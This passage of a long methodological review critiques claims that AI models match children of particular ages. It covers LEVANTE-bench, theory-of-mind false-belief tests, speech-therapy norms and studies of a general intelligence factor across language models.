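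The top and bottom of the table are in the same order with either correction. The size effect in mathematics could therefore appear even if small models mostly guess and large models are mostly right. Young children guess too, so the match between them and small models may be real, but it would not show that the models share the children's misunderstandings.

The published mental rotation results have the same problem. The divergences were low and hardly varied between models or ability bands, even though none of the models could do the task. If 70 percent of children choose the right shape and a model chooses each shape half the time, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. Shuffling the options makes an even split likely, because a model that always answers A picks the right shape in about half the runs and the mirror image in the rest. Its answers then look like those of a child who can't decide.

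Accuracy does not fully explain the divergence between models and children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the divergence depended more on the particular model and, with a few exceptions, changed little from one ability band to the next. Some models may have repeatedly given the same wrong answer, which would put them far from every group of children. For example, a model that always chose the pond would be about 23 nats from the middle group in the table.

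Researchers could settle the question by comparing only the wrong answers. Half of the children who got "puddle" wrong chose the pond. A model that makes the same errors as the children should choose the pond in about half of its wrong answers, while one that picks at random should choose it in a third. The LEVANTE data would allow this analysis for any question with enough wrong answers.

Even a close match would need careful interpretation, because the children's answers and the model's vary for different reasons. Different children know different things, and each child usually answers a question once. The model's answers vary because the order of the options changes and because the software picks each word partly at random. Developers can adjust that randomness with a setting called temperature, which could move the model's distribution of answers closer to the children's or further away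 without changing what the model has learned or making it any more or less like a child.

### German and Spanish

Models also took the tests in German and Spanish. Tan and colleagues used LEVANTE's translated questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the general instructions. Accuracy in both languages correlated fairly strongly with accuracy in English. Many models scored lower on vocabulary than in English, and models of some sizes also scored lower on mathematics. Some models took the German and Spanish versions only once instead of ten times, and a single run can't show how a model's answers are distributed.

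The researchers argue that a model sold as multilingual should perform equally well in every language, so its scores in different languages can be compared directly. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but comparing the scores directly assumes that the questions are equally hard in all three languages. LEVANTE does not expect this of its language tasks. It tells translators of the sentence task that difficulties should match approximately and that a new language will need some new questions. It is still working out how much the vocabulary test varies between languages. A lower vocabulary score in German might mean that the model knows less German, or that some of the German words are rarer than the English ones.

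According to LEVANTE's *How we validate translations*, human reviewers check the questions for bad translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each translation for meaning, tone and suitability for children to help them decide where to look first. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the models that Tan and colleagues tested. Reviewers may be more likely to recheck wording it has trouble interpreting, which could make the translated tests slightly easier for it than for the other models. The effect is probably small because people make the final decisions.

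LEVANTE's researchers rule out statements that children in one country scored higher than children in another, so the children's scores can't be used, as they normally would be, to help show whether a translated question is harder. One reason is that the children at one pilot site took the tests on tablets in their classrooms, while those at another were volunteers from an online database who used whatever computer or tablet they had at home. Frank and colleagues add that studies of children's learning generally fail to find the kinds of measurement invariance needed to compare scores between countries. In M3GIA, which covers six languages, Song and colleagues instead set the human average in each language to 100, which assumes that the groups are equally able.

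They do let researchers run the same analysis at each site and compare the results, for instance to see whether reading and home environment are related in both places. Cardinal, in *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation*, recommends caution even here, because a correlation can mislead if a test is too easy for one of the groups. GPT 5.3's perfect score in mathematics is an extreme case of a test being too easy.

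If a classroom in Bogotá and a home in Leipzig are too different for a comparison of average scores, the test conditions for a model are more different still, because it receives each question separately, as text and resized pictures. Tan and colleagues mostly follow the project's rule. They emphasise patterns across tasks, questions and answers, and do not claim that any model has reached the level of a particular age.

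Two thirds of the children in LEVANTE-bench were in Colombia, while the main results for models come from the English tests. If the children's answers are pooled across countries, as they appear to be, the vocabulary comparison sets models' English answers against mostly Spanish answers from children. This mismatch matters little for pattern matrices, which contain no words. For vocabulary, it would be better to compare the models' Spanish answers with those of the Colombian children.

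### Prompts, token limits and picture size

Before the main study, Tan and colleagues tested how much a model's score depends on the prompt. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, got 71.8 percent of the vocabulary questions right with a basic prompt. Its score fell to 48.2 percent when they asked it to reason step by step, but rose to 84.1 percent when they also made the layout clearer, added hints and told the model that it was a vocabulary expert.

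If the questions were all equally hard, the gap between 48.2 and 84.1 percent would equal about two points on the Rasch scale, after allowing for guessing among four options. The model would move up two of the ability bands that the researchers use for children, with no change in its vocabulary.

The researchers compared eight prompts across five models and six tasks, and none was best for every model or task. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the small Qwen model's vocabulary score but raised its mathematics score from 29.6 to 57.0 percent. A prompt that included telling the model it was an expert raised one InternVL model's matrix score by 12.7 points, but an expert prompt lowered a smaller InternVL model's score by 20.3 points, to below chance. The researchers chose a short prompt because its worst results were better than those of the alternatives. Using the same prompt for every model treats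 them equally, but the scores don't show how well each model could do with the prompt that suits it best.

Test makers deal with this problem for children by fixing the instructions before they collect norms, but a model has no norms of its own. Changing the model's prompt shifts its position relative to the children, whose results stay the same.

The limits on answer length may also have hurt some models' performance. Open models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and commercial models 2,048, including any reasoning in the reply. In preliminary tests, small models sometimes reached the limit before answering. The benchmark's code, langcog's *LEVANTE VLM Benchmark*, includes a routine that doubles the limit and tries again for GPT 5.3, which suggests the original limit was sometimes too low for that model. A tight limit would probably hurt performance most on matrix puzzles, because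 a model may need to describe the eight pictures in the pattern and test several rules before it answers.

Small images may also handicap the models. In a three-by-three matrix that fills a 512-pixel image, each cell is about 170 pixels wide, which is plenty for a simple shape but perhaps too little for fine detail. In KidGym, sharper pictures greatly improved some models' counting. Tan and colleagues list image size among the choices that might affect individual models. Repeating the counting and matrix questions at a higher resolution would be an easy way to measure the effect.

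The questions are also public, so some models may have trained on them. Tan and colleagues do not consider this critical because their conclusions don't centre on absolute scores, but contamination would also affect the comparisons with children. A model that had memorised the answers would look less like a child for a reason unrelated to how it reasons. It would answer hard questions as accurately as easy ones, which would lower its correlation with children's difficulties, and it would never choose the wrong options that children choose, which would raise its divergence from them.

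The LEVANTE-bench paper does not assign an age to any model, despite the "smarter than a 5th grader" question in its subtitle. The project's code does include a dashboard function for "model age equivalency". Anyone who uses it will first have to choose a prompt, and for the small Qwen model that choice alone could change the resulting age considerably.

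## Theory-of-mind tests and the claim that a model matches a six-year-old

The best-known claim that an AI model matches a child of a certain age concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of theory-of-mind tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in past studies. His claim is older than the comparison with six-year-olds in Chen and colleagues' BabyVision, and other researchers have examined it much more closely.

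### The false-belief task

Most of these tests involve a false belief, which is something a character believes but the test-taker knows is wrong. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The test-taker must say where John will look for the cat when he gets back. The right answer is the basket, and a child who chooses the box has confused John's knowledge with their own. Psychologists call this an unexpected transfer task, or the Sally-Anne test after the characters in a classic version.

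In the other common version, the unexpected contents task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside, and the test-taker has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

Children usually begin to pass theory-of-mind tests at about four, according to an account quoted in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of four to six. The age depends on the version of the task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) notes that psychologists have found signs of the ability in younger children by reducing demands unrelated to theory of mind.

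### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 language models 20 tasks of each kind. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2024. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote new ones.

Each model had to continue the stories. After the popcorn story, one prompt had Sam open the bag and see what was inside, and a separate prompt had her phone a friend to say what she had just found. GPT-4 continued the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 runs of each.

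A model could get the second prompt right by assuming that characters are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added to each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn task's controls, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Swapping the popcorn and the chocolate produced four more stories. A model solved the task only if it answered both prompts correctly for all eight stories, for a total of 16 correct answers.

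GPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 unexpected contents tasks and 12 of the 20 unexpected transfer tasks. The figures for children came from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The children in those studies took different tasks, mostly under more lenient scoring.

Kosinski's scoring counts a task as solved only if all 16 prompts are answered correctly, and in this respect the comparison with children was unfair to GPT-4. A six-year-old who answered each prompt correctly 95 percent of the time, making mistakes independently, would solve only 44 percent of the tasks (0.95¹⁶). To solve 75 percent, the child would have to get more than 98 percent of the prompts right.

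The 75 percent also means something different for a group of children than for GPT-4. GPT-4's score is the share of tasks that one model solved. A group of six-year-olds can average 75 percent on a task even if no child scores 75 percent, for example if three quarters of them pass it every time and the rest always fail it.

The results for GPT-3.5, an older model, show how much the age equivalent depends on the method. In an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the model solved 90 percent of the tasks, which Kosinski described as the level of seven-year-olds. Its score fell to 60 percent after Kosinski revised the stories in response to reviewers, and to 20 percent, below the average for three-year-olds, when the control stories were included. The same model was compared with the same children's figures each time, because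 nobody had given children the revised tasks.

### Ullman's altered stories

Many of those changes responded to criticism. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's original stories, which GPT-3.5 had passed, and made small edits that should have changed the answer. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 still gave the original answer.

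| Change to the story | Old answer, now wrong | Probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95 |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98 |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87 |
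| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99 |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets 5 times 5 and 3 times 7 right but not 213 times 261, it has probably memorised some answers without learning to multiply, however many easy problems it gets right.

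Kosinski replies that a few failures chosen by a critic don't show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 may not have understood what "transparent" means. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by changing the transparent-bag story one step at a time. They found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski, since the missing inference is common sense, but knowing that people learn things by seeing them is also a basic part of theory of mind.

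People also do worse on altered stories, although Hu and colleagues note that the models scored significantly lower than people did. For GPT-3.5, Kosinski's own controls largely confirmed Ullman's criticism, since the model lost two thirds of its remaining successes when it also had to recognise true beliefs. GPT-4's score, which was 95 percent before any of the changes, fell much less.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

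Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, argue that the two sides were answering different questions. One is whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, and the other is whether it uses the same process to infer it. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models concerns the answers, while critics mostly use altered stories to test the process.

They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red mark on its forehead looks in a mirror. Reaching for its own forehead is a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children.

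A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports a study with 1,907 human participants in which Meta's LLaMA2 beat people at detecting faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. Further tests suggested that the model tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should test for other simple explanations, such as learned associations, as they do with animals.

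Models can also fail a theory-of-mind test because of how the story is written. A written story draws attention to everything it mentions. If the text adds that Sam can't smell what is in a transparent bag, a reader may suspect that the smell matters and that Sam will have to rely on the label. Children who watch the scene acted out with puppets don't get this misleading hint.

An age equivalent compares only a model's answers with children's. That is enough to support a claim about how many of these stories the model gets right, but people who hear "six-year-old" usually expect the model to handle other social situations as a six-year-old would. To do so, the model needs a process that works in the same situations as the child's, even if the details differ.

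In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how models and adults choose their moves by having them play repeated games against a computer. They tested which of several strategies best predicted each player's choices. A player might repeat moves that had worked, predict the opponent's next move from its past moves, or also consider how the opponent would react to the player's own moves. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the adults. The method can only compare strategies the researchers thought of, but it can distinguish between players who have the same score.

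### Newer models, pictures and languages

False-belief stories are now easy for the best models. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories using Ullman's principles, because newer models may have seen the originals in training. Models trained to reason before answering handled the changes better than earlier models. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt they have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

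Adding pictures to false-belief tests affects newer models less than older ones. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) cites an earlier test with videos in which GPT-4V recognised true beliefs well but consistently failed on false ones. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of nearly 100 percent to a character looking where someone with a false belief would look. Its answers followed the same pattern when the story came with images, while GPT-4o's were inconsistent.

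*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of stories, based on a booklet of theory-of-mind tasks. An AI model wrote new stories at a second-grade level, and people checked and corrected them. The table shows the percentage of illustrated stories for which every answer was right. All the information needed to answer the questions was also in the text.

| Type of story | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
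|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 84.4 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Intentions | 66.7 | 95.2 | 85.7 |
| What someone can see | 87.5 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| Beliefs about another person's wishes | 25.0 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| All stories | 81.0 | 92.5 | 88.0 |

In one of the stories about wishes, Leo asks for a toy car, then shouts to his mother that he wants a robot instead. She doesn't hear him, but the cars have sold out, so she buys a robot and tells Leo that the shop had none of the toy he asked for. The last question is why he is surprised when he opens the bag. People got everything right in only a quarter of these stories, which were written for second-graders. They probably understood most of them but lost credit for whole stories by leaving something out of an explanation.

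Stories that require the picture may still be harder. In a preliminary test on the original booklet, Gemini 3 Pro solved 29 of 31 text-based stories but only 5 of 8 that depended on images.

Acting on an understanding of beliefs is also harder than answering questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and carry out actions that leave someone with a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34 percent, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded.

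Language may matter as well. *XToM* (2025) presents a test in five languages that people checked for quality, and reports serious limits in how consistently models reason about mental states across languages. Its findings concern models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so newer ones may do better.

### Four chatbots and a test of cognitive development

A single ability is a narrow basis for assigning a model an age. In *Species of Mind*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek several tests that psychologists had already used with children and young adults. The main test has 85 questions on areas such as mathematics, logic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. ChatGPT scored 90.4 percent, Gemini 87.9, Grok 78.0 and DeepSeek 66.1. Fifteen-year-olds averaged 45.9 percent, 18-year-olds 56.5 and university students 69.6.

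The chatbots scored at a much younger age level on a simpler test. The test-taker has to find a missing shape in a four-by-four grid where every row and column must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. Eight-year-olds get nearly all of these puzzles right. When the chatbots received the puzzles in the same form as the children, even the strongest scored far below the five-year-olds, and two of them called the puzzles unsolvable or gave irrelevant answers. When the researchers presented the same puzzles in a form that the chatbots could process more easily, ChatGPT and Gemini solved them all, which put them at or above an eight-year-old's level.

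Demetriou and colleagues make a stronger claim about the structure of abilities. Factor analysis needs far more than four test-takers, so they used the four chatbots' results to simulate 300 more (150, according to one figure caption). They found that a factor model like the one for humans fitted the simulated data, with a general factor about as strong.

The simulation can't support that conclusion, because the researchers built a common factor into it. They also made each simulated chatbot's ratings of its own abilities depend on its performance, then reported that self-ratings reflect performance as they do in people.

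They also converted the general scores to an IQ-like scale, on which ChatGPT got 119 and Grok 88. University students averaged 112, although Grok had answered more questions correctly than the students had. The simulated chatbots' scores average close to 100, so scores on this scale seem to be relative to other chatbots. If so, Grok's 88 means it did worse than the average chatbot in the study, and can't be compared with a person's IQ.

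A later version, *Profiles of Mind* (2026), calls the structure in humans and models "highly similar". It still compares only four chatbots, too few to test the claim.

### Speech-therapy norms

*HumBEL* (Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani, 2024) used a test that already has age equivalents, the CELF-5, which speech therapists use to assess the language of people aged 5 to 21. A licensed therapist evaluated the answers that InstructGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, gave on parts of the test that suit a text-only model.

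| Task | Score (percent) | Age equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Using language appropriately in social situations | 39 | Under 3 years |
| Choosing the two words that go together best | 28 | 5 years 3 months |
| Making a sentence from given words | 85 | 12 years 7 months |
| Repeating a sentence | 96 | Over 21 years 5 months |

The social score is low partly because of the medium, since the assessment includes gestures and starting a conversation. The high score for repeating sentences has the same problem as the Wechsler memory scores, because the sentence was still in the model's prompt.

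The questions in the word task get harder, and the examiner stops after four wrong answers in a row, on the assumption that a child who has failed the easier questions will fail the rest. That assumption didn't hold for InstructGPT, which missed easy pairs like "shirt" and "jacket" but recognised hard ones like "copious" and "teem". Without the stopping rule, its age equivalent rose from 5 years 3 months to 7 years 5 months. With the rule in place, its age equivalent ranged from 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months depending on the prompt.

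Sicilia and colleagues warn against treating these results as the model's intellectual age. They suggest that percentile ranks, which speech therapists use more often, may be a better measure.

### Why a child's age does not describe a model

Any score within the range of children's averages has an age equivalent, even if it comes from a model that has nothing else in common with them. An age equivalent is informative about a child because many abilities develop together. An adult who hears that a child reads like a six-year-old can make a fair guess at how well the child counts or ties shoelaces.

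This predictive power comes from differences in age, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose researchers give children aged 3 to 12 a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test. Age accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each, and the tests have nothing else in common. Each test then has a loading of √0.8, or 0.89, on age, so the correlation between them is 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8. A child's vocabulary score predicts the rotation score well, but only because it indicates roughly how old the child is. Among children who are all exactly seven, the correlation would be zero.

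A model has no age that its vocabulary could indicate. Its scores may rise together for other reasons, such as more training, but a model that matches six-year-olds on one test need not match them on another. In LEVANTE-bench, larger models knew more words but were no better at mental rotation. The CoreCognition results also support this, since models did well on abilities that children develop late and poorly on those they develop early.

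Suppose a model has an age equivalent of 3 in mental rotation and 12 in vocabulary. The mean is 7.5, so someone might describe it as having the mind of a seven-year-old. To see what this predicts, suppose that children's ability in each area rises by 0.4 points a year on the Rasch scale, and take a rotation question and a vocabulary question that the average child of 7.5 gets right half the time. The model is 4.5 years below that child in rotation and 4.5 years above in vocabulary, a difference of 1.8 points each way. Ignoring guessing, its chances are

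Rotation: exp(−1.8) / (1 + exp(−1.8)) = 0.14

Vocabulary: exp(1.8) / (1 + exp(1.8)) = 0.86

The mean age predicts 50 percent for both questions and is wrong by 36 percentage points each time. It is no better at predicting a third ability, such as counting, because the two scores don't show how well the model counts.

The mean age equivalent isn't well defined. If the vocabulary test stops at age 12, the model's result is "above 12". Treating it as 12 gives a mean of 7.5, while treating it as 18 gives 10.5. A year of age equivalent can also represent very different amounts of improvement in rotation and in vocabulary, so an average of the two is hard to interpret.

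### An age as a label for one task

The best defence of age comparisons is that they show readers how hard a task is. Few people know whether 75 percent is a good score on a false-belief test, but most have some idea of what a six-year-old can do. If nearly all six-year-olds can solve a puzzle and a model can't, that is a clear and useful description of a weakness, whether or not models develop like children.

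A model can be compared with children of a given age if the comparison is limited to a specific task. "GPT-4 solved these stories about as often as six-year-olds solve similar ones" is a reasonable summary of Kosinski's result, provided that the difference in scoring is also mentioned. "GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old" implies much more than Kosinski tested. The children also need to take the same test under the same scoring, as in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024), which compared 11 models with 73 children aged 7 to 10.

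Even a careful age label stops being useful once nearly everyone passes the test, because the score no longer corresponds to a particular age. GPT-5 makes almost no mistakes on a simple false-belief story, and the same is true of most ten-year-olds and most adults, so the task can't be used to distinguish between them.

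## Whether models have a general factor of intelligence

Children's scores on different tests rise together as they get older. Scores also tend to rise together across models, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at reading too. Some researchers take this as a sign that models, like people, have a general factor of intelligence.

In AI, "general intelligence" usually means a machine's ability to do most of what a person can do, which is easy to confuse with a general factor of intelligence. A general factor describes how scores on different tests correlate across many models, and it could be strong even if every model did worse than a five-year-old on every test.

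### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

The best-known study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In March 2024, they downloaded the scores of thousands of language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 text-only tests. Half the models had 7.24 billion parameters or fewer, and all are now long out of date. The study still matters because later researchers have used the same method on newer models.

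Ilić and Gignac matched each test to a broad ability in CHC theory.

| Broad ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag), school word problems (GSM8K), some elementary mathematics questions |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three sets of mathematics questions, from elementary school to algebra and statistics |
| Reading and writing | Passages on European history, passages on US history, sentences with a missing word (WinoGrande) |
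| Domain-specific knowledge | Questions on law and ethics, on health, and on miscellaneous subjects |

Across the models, every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73. In people, the average correlation between ability tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in human samples.

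Beyond a general factor, the models' scores did not show the structure of human cognitive abilities. Ilić and Gignac had planned a factor model with four broad abilities below the general factor, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with domain-specific knowledge.

Their correlations suggest why the four abilities did not separate. HellaSwag, which they classed as fluid reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with the missing-word test, which they classed as reading, but at only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics questions, which they also classed as fluid reasoning. A test classed as fluid reasoning may therefore correlate more closely with tests of other abilities when models take it.

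The general factor may look stronger in models than in people partly because the models' tests were more reliable. Some had thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than test batteries for people do, with nothing on visual processing, memory or speed. But this narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

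### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Intelligence tests are supposed to present problems that are new to the test-taker. A pupil who has spent a year practising matrix puzzles may get a high score without being any better at reasoning. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, which probably includes many questions like those in the tests.

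The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar objection in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Engineers had built Watson to answer *Jeopardy!*-style questions. Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests, which a computer would have to take without any preparation designed for them.

The 12 tests can't show whether the general factor reflects reasoning or learned knowledge. None measures fluid reasoning well, since two of the three tests in the fluid-reasoning group are mathematics tests and none uses pattern matrices. A set of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. Arithmetic is also strongly related to the general factor in people, but mathematics is both a school subject and a reasoning task, so this result fits either interpretation.

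### Later studies

Newer data show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first principal component (the weighted total that captures the most variance) accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

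These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 54 percent of the variance with 12 tests and 60 percent with five, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are more closely related.

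Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released after September 2024. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Many newer models also score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Krakauer accepts that the later data are too few to confirm a change.

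### "Winner takes all" in M3GIA

These studies mostly concern language models, but Song and colleagues make a similar claim about multimodal models, based on M3GIA. They sorted their models into four groups, one for commercial models and three for open models of different sizes. Within a group, the same two models usually had the two best scores on each ability. Song and colleagues call this "winner takes all" and regard it as "compelling evidence" that a general factor has emerged in large models.

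The results fit the claim better in some groups of models than in others. Among the large open models, InternVL came first on all five abilities. Among the commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first on four, and GPT-4o was best at reading. Each of the three medium-sized models came first on at least one ability, but the gaps between them were small enough to be due to chance, so that group's results neither support nor refute the claim.

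A model can also score highest on every test without having a general ability. InternVL's image encoder had 6 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the encoder of any other model in its group. A developer with a large budget can improve the image encoder, the language model and the training data at the same time. The resulting model would do better on most tests, even if each improvement affected only some of them.

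### Training compute as a common cause

The main rival explanation for the general factor is that models differ in training compute, the amount of computation their developers used to train them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families, which are sets of models of different sizes that a developer trained in a similar way. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance in the models' benchmark scores.

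They estimated each model's training compute with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ruan and colleagues then related each model's score on a component, S, to its compute:

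S ≈ θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the constant ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute, for example by using better data. Within a family, this line accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the first component.

An invented example shows how compute alone could produce a general factor. Suppose 12 models take a history test and a programming test. Four models were trained at each of three levels of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the average score on each test by 10 points. Within each level, the two skills are unrelated, so a model that scores above average in history is as likely to score below average in programming as above it. In the table, each pair of numbers gives a model's history score, then its programming score.

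| Training compute | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 10²² | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 10²³ | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |

Within each row, the correlation between history and programming is zero. Across all 12 models, each test has a variance of 91.7 and the covariance is 66.7, so the correlation is 66.7/91.7, or 0.73, which is also the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found. With 12 such tests instead of two, factor analysis would find a general factor that accounted for 73 percent of the variance, although the skills have nothing in common except that compute improves them all.

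### How much size explains

Compute is often unknown, so researchers tend to use the number of parameters instead. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general score, or 0.62 when they compared ranks. The general score rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

This is too weak to explain the whole factor. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, so the number of parameters should correlate at about 0.81 × 0.62, or 0.5, with a typical test. Among models of the same size, the average correlation between tests would then be about

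(0.73 − 0.5²) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.64

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed real scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult text puzzles. Removing the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. A conventional factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns then added the number of parameters to the factor model and converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 percent. Three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent.

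When Kearns converted the scores but left out the number of parameters, the result was almost the same, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the change of scale split the dominant factor, and the analysis does not show that the factor was only size.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of compute, since one model may have trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size. Some of the correlation that remains after adjusting for size could still come from compute or from better data. When Krakauer removed the general improvement in scores over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. But release date is an incomplete measure too, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in compute.

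Even a perfect adjustment would not tell us how the models work. Extra compute might build one mechanism that a model uses for both history and programming, or it might improve many separate mechanisms at once. Either would produce a general factor. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers would have to examine the models' internal workings, or damage one ability and see whether others get worse.

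### Models that share a base

All these studies treat each model as a separate case, as psychologists treat each person in a sample. But many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few base models. A developer trains a base model a little more and uploads the result under a new name. The new model inherits most of the base model's strengths and weaknesses.

In an extreme case, a sample of 500 models might descend from only two base models. If one base model was better at both history and programming, scores on the two tests would correlate strongly across the 500 models. But the sample would contain little more evidence than a comparison of two models, and whenever two models differ on both tests, the scores correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively.

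To address this problem, Ilić and Gignac removed 85 percent of their original 3,862 models. Their strictest filter dropped models with similar names and the same number of parameters, and their results barely changed when they used looser filters. However, names are a poor guide to ancestry, because two adaptations of the same base model can have completely different names. The median model in their sample has 7.24 billion parameters, about the same as Mistral 7B, a popular base for adaptations. Many of the 591 remaining models could therefore be descended from it.

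Treating models that share a base as independent cases also makes the results look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.59 for the correlation between parameters and general ability. If their models were equivalent to only 60 independent cases, the interval would be about 0.33 to 0.70. Kearns's much larger sample has the same problem, since the leaderboard it came from covered only 64 architectures.

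M3GIA's sample is far smaller, and ten of the models in its results table belong to just two families, LLaVA and Mini-Gemini.

### A definition of general intelligence with ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) without looking for a general factor. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory.

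"A Definition of AGI" divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on CHC's broad abilities, and gives each 10 points. It describes tasks for each ability, many of them adapted from human tests. An AI that could do them all would score 100. The table shows the paper's scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
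| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
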